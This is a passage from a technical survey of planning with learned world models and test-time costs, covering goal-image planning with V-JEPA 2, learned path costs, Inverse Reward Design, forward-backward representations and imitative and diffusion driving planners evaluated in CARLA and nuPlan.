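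The user did some of the planning in the pick-and-place tests by supplying three photographs: one of the object in the gripper, one of it near its destination and one of it in place. The robot planned towards the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. According to *V-JEPA 2*, without the intermediate images the robot would have to plan over longer horizons, where prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. The extra photographs may also help explain why the robot succeeded more often at placing a box than at grasping one from a single photograph, even though grasping seems easier.

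The developers also ran the same kind of planner and cost function with Cosmos, a video-generation model they had adapted to predict the results of robot actions. With Cosmos, the robot reached the target position in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. Choosing each action took 4 minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC, even though the planner tested ten times as many plans with V-JEPA 2-AC. A goal image is useful only if the model predicts quickly and accurately enough for the planner to compare the predicted results of many plans with the image.

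V-JEPA 2-AC must infer from the camera image which way "left" and "forward" are, which is a practical weakness because the robot's base is often out of view. Supplying a goal image does not fix this. The developers manually tried several camera positions before finding one that worked for all their tests.

Later systems use the same form of cost with larger models. *RoboJEPA* (2026) trains a similar predictor on a much larger mixture of recordings from different robots. Song and colleagues trained one predictor for several simulated and real environments and planned with the squared distance $\lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$. Planning with this predictor succeeded 72.1% of the time on average across five simulated tasks, compared with 64.6% for the best earlier method, which used a separate model for each environment. It did slightly worse than that method in a maze (56.2% compared with 60.4%).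 These results support the idea that one reward-free model can be used for many tasks, at least when a user can photograph the goal.

Now suppose the user gives the car a photograph from the far end of the bend. If the planner looks 12 seconds ahead, all three routes can end with the car at that spot, waiting there if it arrives early, so they all have a cost near zero and the choice between them is arbitrary. If the planner looks only 8 seconds ahead, only B gets the car there in time, so B has the lowest cost. Even if the photograph shows a car neatly in its lane, it doesn't constrain how the car gets there.

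### When a similar picture is far away

A goal image can also mislead the planner about distance. In DotWall, the two-room world of Mylonas and Spyropoulos, the original cost was the mean squared difference between two encoded images:

$$c_{\text{raw}}(z,z_g) = \frac{\lVert z-z_g\rVert_2^2}{256\times 1280}$$

The encoder divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 1,280 numbers. The cost is the average squared difference between these numbers and those for the goal image. To test the cost without the world model, the researchers placed the ball at every legal position and compared each picture with the goal picture. The cost usually fell as the ball approached the goal from nearby, but farther away it could be low even when the ball was on the wrong side of the wall. A second encoder, DINOv2, had the same problem to a different degree.

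The ball may have to move through higher-cost positions to reach the doorway. If the planner's horizon ends before the ball gets through, the right first move looks worse than staying put. A longer horizon could reveal the benefit of the detour, but it would also enlarge the search and increase prediction errors.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos corrected the cost with an adapter, a small network that transforms both latent states before the planner compares them. It starts out making no change, so planning begins with the raw cost. They trained it in stages:

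1. The planner attempts the task from starting points close to the goal, where the raw cost works fairly well.
2. The researchers record the attempts and remove loops in which the ball returned to an earlier position.
3. They pair observations from each successful attempt, treating the later one as closer to the goal.
4. They also rank observations from failed attempts by their similarity to successful routes.
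5. They train the adapter on these pairs, use the new cost to collect more attempts, and then move the starting points farther out.

For an earlier observation $e$ and a later one $l$, the training loss is

$$\max\{0,\; m + c_\theta(l,g) - c_\theta(e,g)\}$$

where $c_\theta$ is the adapted cost for the goal $g$. The loss is zero once the later observation costs less than the earlier one by at least the margin $m$. In DotWall, training used 12 goals and 6,121 attempts, of which 5,721 succeeded.

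On new goals, the adapter raised the success rate from 54% to 98% in DotWall and from 82% to 96% in the U-shaped PointMaze. The gains came from the cases that needed a detour. In DotWall, success rose from 4 to 22 of the 23 cases where the wall blocked the direct path. In PointMaze, planning with either cost solved all 25 cases near the goal.

In four new arrangements of the wall and doorway, the cost ranked pairs of positions in the same order as the shortest legal path 85.8% of the time, up from 71.9%. For positions across the wall from the goal, agreement rose from 48.5%, about chance, to 77.1%. The paper does not report planning success in these layouts, so the result supports only the claim that the cost itself improved.

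The adapter is not given the length of the correct path, but it does require a record of which attempts succeeded, so someone has to define success and collect experience before the user supplies a new photograph. This would take more work in larger worlds, because the ball has only two coordinates and the number of starting points needed to cover a space rises rapidly with each additional coordinate.

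### Scoring the whole path

Even a perfect measure of distance to the goal would not distinguish two plans that end in the same place. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Traj-LeWM*, address this with a cost for the whole predicted path. They started from LeWM, a small world model that scores a plan by the squared distance between its predicted endpoint and the goal, and added

$$S_\psi(\tau\,|\,g) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell_\psi\big(z_t,\; z_{t+1}-z_t,\; z_g-z_t,\; \eta_t\big)$$

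At each step, a learned function $\ell_\psi$ takes the latent state, the change to the next latent state, the remaining difference from the goal, and the fraction of the path completed, $\eta_t$. It returns a non-negative number, and the path cost is the average of these numbers over the steps. The planner rescales the endpoint and path costs so that neither dominates, then minimises the endpoint cost plus a weighted path cost.

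Each training pair for $\ell_\psi$ contained an expert trajectory and a worse alternative that should cost more. Some alternatives paired the expert's path with the wrong goal, while others kept the start and end but added noise in between. A third group came from failures of LeWM-style planning in the environment itself, which supplied mistakes that nobody had designed.

| Task | LeWM | With the path cost |
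|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block (Push-T) | 96% | 99% |
| Move a cube (OGBench-Cube) | 74% | 88% |
| Reach with a simulated arm (Reacher) | 86% | 93% |
| Cross between two rooms (Two-Room) | 87% | 94% |

The gain on Push-T is one or two cases out of 50, but the gain on the cube task is substantial. Part of the improvement came from changes to the encoder during training on path preferences, which raised average success from 85.8% to 89.0% even when planning used only the original endpoint score. Adding the path cost during planning raised average success to 93.5%, while using the path cost without the endpoint score gave only 80.3%.

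Huang and colleagues ran two further tests of whether the path cost uses the middle of the path. In the first, they paired successful and failed attempts that had nearly equal endpoint costs, and the path cost ranked the successful one first in 83% to 94% of pairs, depending on the task. In the second, they added noise to the middle of a trajectory while keeping both ends fixed, and the path cost rose in every comparison on three tasks and in 96% of comparisons on the fourth. The first test is better evidence because the network had been trained to penalise noisy paths.

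On a real robot arm, the path cost raised the number of successful short movements from 10 to 14 out of 20 and reduced collisions from 4 to 2. The researchers call this result preliminary, which is reasonable given only 20 trials.

A learned path cost would help the car only if the training examples distinguished the routes. If the expert drivers in the data stayed in their lane, the learned cost would probably be lower for route A than for B or C, but it might not be if they were rally drivers. The user can change the goal image at test time, but the training examples determine what counts as a good path towards it. A user who wants direct control over the route still needs to write a cost for grass.

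### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should not take a stated reward literally, because people can't list every term of a reward in advance. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations but may be no evidence in others.

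"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer expects dirt paths and grass, and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass where possible. The robot later meets lava, which the designer never thought about. The reward doesn't penalise this, so a robot that follows it exactly drives straight into the lava.

The method describes each trajectory $\xi$ by features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of steps on each type of ground, and a reward is a weighted sum of these features. The designer states the weights $\tilde w$ for a training environment $\tilde M$, but the intended weights $w^*$ may differ. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the robot's behaviour when it follows the stated reward in the training environment. The method assumes that designers are more likely to state a reward if it leads to behaviour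 they really want there:

$$P(\tilde w\,|\,w^*,\tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

A larger $\beta$ means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of intended weights:

$$P(w^*=w\,|\,\tilde w,\tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the robot's belief before it sees the stated reward. $\tilde Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Without it, weights that gave a high score to all behaviour would look likely whatever reward the designer stated.

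The training environment has no lava, so the lava feature is zero under every reward the designer could have stated. Both $w^\top\tilde\phi$ and $\tilde Z(w)$ therefore multiply the weight on lava by zero. The stated reward leaves the robot exactly as uncertain as before about whether lava is harmless or terrible.

Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. If it maximised the average reward over all the possible weights, it would behave as though it were certain of the average weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample sets of weights $w_i$ and choose the trajectory that does best in the worst case:

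$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi\; \min_i\; w_i^\top\phi(\xi)$$

Suppose the car's designer wrote "minimise time" while thinking of a single-lane road between walls, with no grass or opposite lane. The stated cost is then no evidence of whether the designer would mind the car driving on either. Suppose also that the car gives each ten-second penalty a 20% chance of being part of the intended cost. The average costs are 12 for A, 10 for B and 11 for C, so the car takes the verge if it minimises the average cost. The worst-case costs are 12, 18 and 19, so it stays in its lane if it minimises the worst-case cost.

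A robot that plans for the worst case needs a reference point for comparison, because adding a constant to a feature can change the worst case, even though it normally doesn't change which plan is best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the average features from the training environment worked best. They also got better results by taking the worst case separately at each step, because no single sample then had to contain the worst weight for every type of ground.

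In grid worlds where lava was absent from training but covered 5% of the ground at test time, a cautious robot using the method avoided lava far better than one that took the reward literally. In another version, two sensors agreed in training, but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The cautious robot went to the real target, where both sensors agreed.

In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava and received only 50 numbers describing each square. It still learned to avoid lava when the designer's reward used those numbers directly. It did worse when the reward used a classifier that could label ground only as dirt, grass or target. The robot then reasoned about ground that the classifier had already labelled, so it had to find a weighted sum of the original numbers that matched the designer's intended behaviour and work out how uncertain that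 sum was. A robot that took the reward literally also did worse, because the classifier could mistake a lava square for the target.

The method makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things even when they are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an unexpected pot of gold, and suggest that the robot should ask the designer about unfamiliar things. The method is slow in complex environments because it must solve many planning problems to compare possible rewards. It also assumes that the true reward is close to some weighted sum of the available features. If ground types were encoded by colour, for example, there might be no such sum.

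*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, makes explicit that the robot also has to know the set of rewards the designer chose from and how it would behave under each. It has to know the training environment too, and designers don't usually record which situations they had in mind. The original experiments used simulated designers whose mistakes followed a simple pattern, so they don't show how well the method would handle the mistakes people make when writing rewards.

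### Policies that accept any reward

All of these costs need a planner to search through candidate actions. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, developed a way to do most of that work during training. Their method also starts from the discounted visit count, but counts from a particular state and action. Let $M^\pi(s,a,s',a')$ be the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a'$ in state $s'$ after starting with action $a$ in state $s$. The value of that first action is

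$$Q^\pi_r(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} M^\pi(s,a,s',a')\,r(s',a')$$

The visit counts contain no reward, so the agent can learn them first. There are far too many to store, so two networks approximate them. A forward network $f$ describes where a state and action lead, and a backward network $b$ describes how to reach a state and action:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s',a') \approx f(s,a,z)^\top b(s',a')\,\rho(s',a')$$

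Here $\rho$ is the distribution of the training data, and each vector $z$ selects a different policy. At test time, the user's reward becomes one such vector, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value:

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[r(s,a)\,b(s,a)\big], \qquad \pi_{z_r}(s) = \arg\max_a f(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$$

If training were perfect, this policy would be optimal for every reward. To reach a goal while avoiding the grass verge, the user could set $z = b(\text{goal}) - \lambda\, b(\text{verge})$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty for touching the verge.

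The vector $z$ has a limited number of dimensions, so it can't preserve every detail of a reward. Touati and Ollivier note that the method treats any reward uncorrelated with $b$ as zero. It can therefore ignore a penalty that the user included. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. With fewer, the error in the estimated value can be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

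A simpler version of the method learns the visit counts of one fixed policy, then improves on that policy once for whatever reward the user supplies. This version is not guaranteed to find an optimal policy for every reward, but its training is more stable. Across ten simulated control problems, it performed 24% better on average than the original method when given a new reward without further training.

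A model's inputs limit which rewards a user can give it. *BFM-Zero* (2025) uses forward-backward representations to control a humanoid robot, and a user can give it a new reward without retraining it. But *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) points out that BFM-Zero's backward network receives only the positions and movements of the robot's own body. A user therefore can't get the robot to open a door by rewarding the door's position. *I-BFM* (2026) adds objects and contacts to what the model learns, so that users can include them in a reward.

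## Expert-like outcomes: planning with a model of demonstrated behaviour

A user who writes a cost function for driving has to account for grass, oncoming traffic, red lights and everything else that a good driver takes for granted. Recordings of good drivers already reflect most of this. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore trained a "deep imitative model" to predict what an expert driver would do, so that the user only has to supply a destination and any unusual hazards at test time. They worked on it from 2018 to 2020 and tested it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

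Like many video generators, a deep imitative model predicts without being given an action, so its predictions reflect the habits of the drivers in its training data, which in this case is intended.

### From Bayes' rule to a plan

Let $s = (s_1,\dots,s_H)$ be a trajectory, here a list of positions on the ground, and let $\phi$ stand for what the car observes: a laser scan of its surroundings, its last few positions and the state of the traffic light. The model gives each trajectory a probability density, one step at a time:

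$$q(s|\phi)=\prod_{t=1}^{H} q(s_t\,|\,s_{1:t-1},\phi)$$

Maximum-likelihood training raises the density of the trajectories that experts took. The resulting density $q$ is the imitation prior, and it is high for trajectories that an expert might well drive in the given scene. The prior by itself does not specify a destination, so its samples at a junction may turn left or right.

The user supplies a goal $\mathcal{G}$ and a goal likelihood $p(\mathcal{G}|s,\phi)$, which scores how well a trajectory meets the goal. Bayes' rule combines the two:

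$$p(s|\mathcal{G},\phi)=\frac{q(s|\phi)\;p(\mathcal{G}|s,\phi)}{p(\mathcal{G}|\phi)}$$

The denominator is the same for every trajectory, so it has no effect on which one is best. Taking logarithms and dropping it leaves the planner's objective:

$$s^*=\arg\max_s\;\big[\log q(s|\phi)+\log p(\mathcal{G}|s,\phi)\big]$$

The first term is learned from the recordings and stays fixed after training, while the user can change the second for every trip. $-\log q$ acts as a cost function that nobody had to write by hand. The derivation takes it as given that the goal is reached, so the resulting plan can rely on good luck when the outcome depends on chance.

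The simplest goal likelihood is 1 if the trajectory ends inside a goal set and 0 otherwise. The set can be a few points, a chain of line segments along the route, or a polygon, and the planner looks for the most expert-like trajectory that ends in it. A softer version places a Gaussian around each of $K$ possible end points $g_k$:

$$p(\mathcal{G}|s,\phi)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{N}(g_k;\,s_H,\,\epsilon I)$$

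A trajectory scores well if it ends near any one of the points, and $\epsilon$ controls how near it has to be. Accepting any of the points helps when an expert would never drive to some of them. A user who also cares about arrival speed can give a target for each of the last few positions.

For hazards, Rhinehart and colleagues use an energy-based likelihood, in which $c(s_t)$ is the cost of being at a position:

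$$p(\mathcal{G}|s,\phi)\propto\prod_{t=1}^{H}e^{-c(s_t)}$$

The logarithm of the likelihood is the negative summed cost plus a constant. Multiplying this likelihood by the Gaussian mixture makes the planner head for a destination and avoid hazards on the way.

### Searching for the best trajectory

The imitation prior is a normalising flow, a type of model that turns random numbers into data by a reversible calculation. It computes each position as

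$$s_t=2s_{t-1}-s_{t-2}+m_\theta(s_{1:t-1},\phi)+\sigma_\theta(s_{1:t-1},\phi)\,z_t$$

The first two terms keep the car moving at its current velocity. A network produces $m_\theta$, which corrects that course, and $\sigma_\theta$, which controls how far the random vector $z_t$ can shift it. Because the calculation is reversible, each trajectory corresponds to exactly one sequence of random vectors, and the model can compute the trajectory's density.

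The planner searches over those vectors instead of over positions:

1. It draws a sequence $z$ from a standard Gaussian.
2. The flow turns $z$ into a trajectory.
3. The planner adds the trajectory's log density to its log goal likelihood.
4. It calculates how a small change in $z$ would alter that score, and moves $z$ in the direction that raises it.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the score stops improving.

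The cross-entropy method needs only scores, but this search also needs their gradients, so the flow and the goal likelihood must be differentiable. Rhinehart and colleagues expected searching over $z$ to be numerically easier than searching over positions, though they didn't formally compare the two. Each plan covers four seconds in 40 steps. A conventional route planner supplies the goal points, and a simple feedback controller follows the plan for a while before the car replans.

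### The price of leaving the lane

Suppose that at the bend 98% of experts stay in their own lane (route A), 0.5% drive across the verge (route B), and 1.5% use the opposite lane (route C). All three routes meet the goal equally well, so the planner chooses between them using the imitation prior. Now a pothole appears on route A, and the user assigns it a cost.

| | A: own lane | B: verge | C: opposite lane | Chosen route |
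|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of experts | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.015 | |
| Score without a pothole cost | −0.02 | −5.30 | −4.20 | A |
| Score with a pothole cost of 4 | −4.02 | −5.30 | −4.20 | A |
| Score with a pothole cost of 5 | −5.02 | −5.30 | −4.20 | C |

The planner chooses route A until the pothole cost exceeds $\ln(0.98/0.015)$, about 4.18. Above that, it takes route C into the opposite lane. The user never mentioned oncoming traffic, so the only thing that counted against route C was that experts seldom take it.

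The recordings therefore determine how the car trades off potholes against lane choice. If only one expert in 10,000 used the opposite lane, that lane's score would fall to about −9.21. The car would then stay on route A until the pothole cost exceeded about 5.3, and above that it would cross the verge instead, even though the lane and the verge would be as dangerous as before. To choose a sensible pothole cost, a user has to know how rare the alternatives are in the data, and few users will know this.

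Frequencies are a simplification, because real trajectories vary continuously and $q$ is a density. A rare behaviour can have a higher density than a common one if it varies much less from driver to driver. Suppose that 90% of experts at a junction drive on, and their final positions have a standard deviation of 5 metres, while the other 10% wait, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The peak density over position along the road is then about 5.6 times as high for waiting as for driving on. Without a goal, a planner that maximised $q$ would therefore wait. An earlier flow model of this type sometimes showed no tendency to move off after the car had stopped, and Rhinehart and colleagues fixed those cases by adding the state of the traffic light to its inputs.

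Densities also make the two terms hard to compare. Each term's influence on the choice of plan depends on how much it differs between candidate plans. Over about 8,000 planning rounds, the average $\log q$ of the chosen plans was about 104 and the average log goal likelihood was −4, which Rhinehart and colleagues took to mean that the prior mostly dominates. The averages can't show this, because $\log q$ depends on the unit of length. A trajectory has 80 coordinates, so measuring them in centimetres instead of metres would lower $\log q$ by $80\ln 100$, about 368, without changing the best plan.

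### Driving in CARLA

The expert in these experiments was CARLA's autopilot, a computer program. Rhinehart and colleagues ran it for 25 hours in a simulated town, Town01, among 100 other vehicles and recorded where every vehicle went. "Expert-like" here means like the autopilot, so the results don't show how well the method handles the inconsistency of human drivers.

They tested the planner in Town01 and in Town02, which was absent from the training data. The streets were empty in the static tests and had other traffic in the dynamic tests. An episode was a success if the car reached its destination without a collision. For comparison, they built a model-based planner that learned how the car moves and used the same inputs to search for a low-cost path. The table also shows two versions of the imitative planner. One had to end each plan exactly at one of a set of points, and the other used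 the softer Gaussian mixture.

| Test | Planner | Success | Red lights run | Time in wrong lane | Time off road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town01, static | Model-based | 96% | 78% | 14.3% | 1.94% |
| | Imitative, exact points | 100% | 48% | 0.05% | 0.002% |
| | Imitative, mixture | 96% | 0.83% | 0.01% | 0.08% |
| Town02, static | Model-based | 96% | 73% | 19.6% | 0.75% |
| | Imitative, exact points | 100% | 52% | 0.10% | 0.13% |
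| | Imitative, mixture | 96% | 0.0% | 0.03% | 0.14% |
| Town01, dynamic | Model-based | 64% | 72% | 11.1% | 2.96% |
| | Imitative, exact points | 92% | 26% | 0.05% | 0.012% |
| | Imitative, mixture | 92% | 6.3% | 0.04% | 0.005% |
| Town02, dynamic | Model-based | 48% | 54% | 20.6% | 13.3% |
| | Imitative, exact points | 84% | 35% | 0.13% | 0.38% |
| | Imitative, mixture | 100% | 12% | 0.11% | 0.04% |

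In the static Town01 test, the model-based planner reached its goal as often as the imitative planner with the mixture, but it ran most of the red lights and spent a seventh of its time in the wrong lane. The planner's cost and search may explain these faults, so the results don't clearly show that a model of what is possible leads to bad driving. The cost that Rhinehart and colleagues wrote for it, described in an appendix, included only the distance from the goal, a penalty for coming within two metres of an obstacle, and acceleration, with no term for lanes or traffic lights. The search considered only five steering angles at a single constant throttle, so none of its candidate plans included braking for a light.

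The baseline thus shows what happens when an engineer leaves those terms out, not how a planner with a carefully written cost would have done. With other traffic on the road, the baseline's main problems were that it assumed other cars would keep a constant velocity and couldn't make out lanes in the laser scan. The second problem counts in favour of imitation, because the imitative planner received the same scan and almost never left its lane, so it had learned to keep to one side without anyone defining a lane.

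The two imitative planners shared the same prior but behaved very differently at red lights. When a plan had to end exactly at one of the points, the car ran 48% of the lights in the static Town01 test, even though the points included its current position, which allowed it to stop. With the mixture, it ran fewer than 1%. With line segments or polygons as exact goal sets, the car had a success rate of 84% to 88% in the dynamic tests but ran 33% to 56% of the lights. Learning from a driver who stops at red lights is therefore not enough to make the car stop if the goal favours driving through them.

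Rhinehart and colleagues also tried a "smart" waypointer, which removes distant goal points at a red light and nearby ones at a green light. With the mixture, this reduced the share of red lights run in the dynamic tests to 1.7% in Town01 and zero in Town02. Part of that improvement comes from a hand-written rule about traffic lights, and the prior was meant to supply that kind of knowledge.

Planning contributed to the results as well as imitation. A network that copied the expert directly from the same inputs, without planning over trajectories, succeeded in only 17% of dynamic episodes in Town01 and 36% in Town02, and had most trouble at corners. The best earlier imitation method reached 92% and 66% respectively, but it drove from camera images and its routes were often shorter, so its results are less directly comparable. Nearly all the success rates in the new experiments are multiples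 of 4%, which suggests about 25 episodes per test, so differences of 4 or 8 percentage points would mean little.

### Potholes and misplaced goals

The pothole test checks whether a user can add a hazard the expert never encountered. Rhinehart and colleagues trained the model in Town01 with no examples of potholes. They then scattered simulated potholes on a cost map, typically on the right of the lane about 15 metres before a waypoint, and combined the map with the Gaussian mixture. In the other tests, they kept the mixture but gave the car bad waypoints. Each result comes from ten episodes per town.

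| Waypoints and costs | Town | Success | Time in wrong lane | Potholes hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct waypoints, no pothole cost | Town01 | 100% | 0.00% | 177 of 230 |
| | Town02 | 100% | 0.41% | 82 of 154 |
| Correct waypoints, pothole cost | Town01 | 90% | 1.53% | 10 of 230 |
| | Town02 | 70% | 1.53% | 35 of 154 |
| Half the waypoints are decoys | Town01 | 70% | | |
| | Town02 | 50% | | |
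| All waypoints on the wrong side of the road | Town01 | 100% | 0.34% | |
| | Town02 | 70% | 3.16% | |

In Town01, the car went from hitting 77% of the potholes to hitting 4%, with no further training. As in the three-route example, it avoided them by driving closer to the centre line and occasionally entering the opposite lane. The fall in success is one failed episode in Town01 and three in Town02, too few to estimate the risk precisely. Still, the objective would lead us to expect a fall, because adding pothole cost makes unusual driving more acceptable, and the user had no separate way to specify which unusual driving was dangerous.

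For the decoy test, Rhinehart and colleagues moved half of the waypoints by random distances with a standard deviation of 8 metres. The prior usually favoured the waypoints that remained on the road. It helped less when a decoy landed on a different road at a junction, because an expert might have driven down either road and only the user knows which is right.

In the wrong-side test, every waypoint lay in the oncoming lane, yet the car mostly stayed in its own. To achieve this, the researchers had to increase $\epsilon$, which reduced the penalty for missing a waypoint. An engineer who doesn't know that the waypoints are wrong has no reason to make that change. A loose goal is also a disadvantage when the user wants the car in the oncoming lane, for example to pass a broken-down lorry.

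### Where experts are a poor guide

Experts have bad habits, and maximising $q$ can make a planner repeat them more often than the experts do. If 60% of experts speed on some road, a planner that chooses the more probable behaviour will speed there on every trip. *G2DP* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that learns from recordings of human driving. It cites evidence that such recordings contain noise and breaches of safety rules, which a planner may reproduce.

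Yu and colleagues replayed recordings of human drivers on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving that scores a driver out of 100 for things like collisions, progress and comfort. The human drivers scored 94.03 on an ordinary test and 85.96 on a hard one, though some of the missing points may reflect the scoring rules more than the driving. On a second dataset, recorded by drones over busy streets, the human drivers avoided every collision but scored 79.56 for time to collision, a measure of how close they came to one. A planner that copied them perfectly would come just as close to colliding.

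Rare actions are harder to judge. Few drivers cross into the opposite lane to get around a fallen tree, but most would if they met one. Since $q(s|\phi)$ depends on the scene, an accurate prior would give the detour a high density whenever the tree was visible. But a fallen tree may appear in a handful of recordings or in none, so the model has to extrapolate from ordinary roads, where driving in the opposite lane is almost always a mistake. The prior also doesn't measure whether an unusual action improves on what experts do. If the car could see around the bend and pick a smoother line than any human, that line would score badly because it is unusual.

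The recordings don't show why an action is rare. Experts may avoid it because it is dangerous or illegal, or they may never have needed it. A user who knows the reason can correct the score by adding a cost at test time, as in the pothole experiment, but has to notice the problem first.

### Unfamiliar scenes and a pessimistic ensemble

A density could at least help the car detect plans unlike anything an expert would do. Rhinehart and colleagues tested this in 1,650 ordinary scenes by planning to places the expert had gone and to places 2.5 metres off the road. A simple threshold on the planning score flagged 97.5% of the off-road goals and wrongly flagged about 11% of the goals the expert had reached.

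The warning is less reliable in scenes unlike the training data, where it is most needed. In those scenes, the network's estimate of what an expert would do may itself be wrong, and a dangerous plan can receive a high density. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), by Filos, Tigas and colleagues, including all three developers of deep imitative models, examined this problem. They collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash, looked at the scores four seconds beforehand, and found that a low density under the single model didn't reliably signal the crash.

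Their method, robust imitative planning, trains several imitative models $q_1,\dots,q_K$ on different random samples of the same recordings. The models tend to agree about familiar scenes, because the data leave little room for disagreement, and to differ in strange ones. The variance of $\log q_k$ across the models serves as a warning, and four seconds before a crash it was a useful one. To choose a plan, the pessimistic version gives each trajectory the lowest score that any of the models assigns to it:

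$$s^*=\arg\max_s\Big[\min_k \log q_k(s|\phi)+\log p(\mathcal{G}|s,\phi)\Big]$$

Suppose the car meets the bend in an unfamiliar setting, and three models estimate how likely an expert would be to take each route.

| | A: own lane | B: verge | C: opposite lane | Chosen route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.69 | C |
| Model 2 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.02 | B |
| Model 3 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | A |
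| Lowest estimate | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.02 | A |
| Highest estimate | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.69 | B |

A planner with only model 1 would drive into the opposite lane, and one with only model 2 would drive over the verge. Route A isn't the most likely route under either model, but it isn't unlikely under any model. Filos and colleagues also tried averaging the log densities, which is less pessimistic and also selects A here. Taking the highest estimate is optimistic, because it scores each route only by the model under which that route is most likely.

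All the planners were trained on Town01 and tested on roads not found there. The table gives the share of trips the car finished without an accident or traffic offence, in 40 to 110 trials per type of scene.

| Scene | One model | Highest estimate | Average | Lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74% | 69% | 84% | 87% |
| Hills | 70% | 75% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| Busy town | 47% | 51% | 65% | 63% |
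| Roundabouts | 20% | 6% | 38% | 42% |

Pessimism and averaging both beat the single model everywhere, and neither is clearly better. The relative gain on roundabouts is large, but the car still failed more than half the time. (The paper's text gives the single model's result there as "almost 0%", but its table gives 20%.) On recordings of real traffic in Boston and Singapore, the pessimistic ensemble also predicted the driver's next actions more accurately than a single model, though neither controlled a car in that test.

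An ensemble can only expose mistakes that its members don't share. The models learn from the same autopilot in the same town, so they may all be wrong about a roundabout in the same way, and then the lowest score is as misleading as any other. A variant that chooses among 64 standard trajectories taken from the recordings was about 20 times faster and worked well on familiar roads, but noticeably worse on new ones.

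For scenes where pessimism isn't enough, Filos and colleagues have an expert take over when the variance passes a threshold, and the models train on what the expert does. Success on the hardest scenes rose with the number of these demonstrations. Updating a model this way can also make it lose earlier skills, a problem Filos and colleagues left open.

### Driving planners in 2025 and 2026

Later planners keep the combination of a learned driving prior and a cost at test time, but most use a newer kind of generative model. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a trajectory remains, and flow matching follows a similar path from noise to data. *Diffusion Planner*, from *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025), is a widely used example. To include a cost $E$, the planner nudges the half-finished trajectory towards lower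 cost at some of the steps, aiming to sample from

$$p^*(s|\phi)\propto p(s|\phi)\,e^{-\lambda E(s)}$$

where $p(s|\phi)$ is the learned prior and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the cost. This is Bayes' rule with the same energy-based likelihood as in the pothole experiment. But these planners draw a sample, whereas a deep imitative model looks for the single best-scoring trajectory. With a pothole cost of 5 and $\lambda=1$, exact sampling at the bend would choose route A 25% of the time, B 19% and C 56%. The verge, which the maximising planner never selects in this example, becomes a regular choice.

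Yu and colleagues measured how much such a cost helps in nuPlan simulations where the car's earlier decisions affect the situations it faces later. Their cost is a grid of the area around the car that changes over time. It combines progress along the route with a second network's predictions of how likely other road users are to occupy each square. On the hard test, the planner scored 76.70 without a cost and 80.05 with the grid, and its collision-avoidance score rose from 89.24 to 92.83. A simpler cost, based on distances to individual vehicles, lowered the overall score to 74.74 even when given those vehicles' true future positions. It caused abrupt late manoeuvres, and the comfort score dropped by 10 points.

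The details of the cost mattered even with a good prior. When Yu and colleagues removed the term for progress, the car braked too much and other vehicles rear-ended it more often. Strong costs also made the driving worse, as did applying costs early in the denoising, when the overall shape of the trajectory is still forming. The best setting applied them only in the last two of ten steps. Some older planners that finish with hand-written rules do about as well on this test, the best of them scoring 80.08.

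*GuidedWAM* (Su, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) added penalties to three published world action models for driving without retraining them. These models learn to generate a plan together with video of the road ahead. One penalty applied to plans that came within half a metre of the road's edge, as estimated from the front cameras. With it, overall scores on the hard part of NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short plans, rose by 1.8 to 3.6 points from starting scores between 30.0 and 37.8. A penalty for coming close to other vehicles, which the researchers assumed would hold their speed, did not prevent collisions.

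They also compared two ways of using the same cost with an exact map of the road. The first applies the cost while the model generates the plan, and the second applies it afterwards to push the finished plan back onto the road.

| Model | Measure | No cost | Cost during generation | Correction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLaW | Overall score | 30.0 | 34.8 | 37.7 |
| | Comfort | 57.9 | 58.0 | 51.2 |
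| DriveWAM | Overall score | 35.9 | 39.2 | 40.3 |
| | Comfort | 73.0 | 71.4 | 66.0 |
| SimWAM | Overall score | 37.8 | 39.2 | 41.0 |
| | Comfort | 72.8 | 71.6 | 65.3 |

Correcting the finished plan kept more cars on the road than applying the cost during generation, but it made consecutive plans less consistent, which is what the comfort measure records here. When the cost is applied during generation, the prior can smooth the rest of the trajectory around the change. A passenger might prefer the smoother ride, but if leaving the road is the main danger, correcting the finished plan looks better on this evidence.

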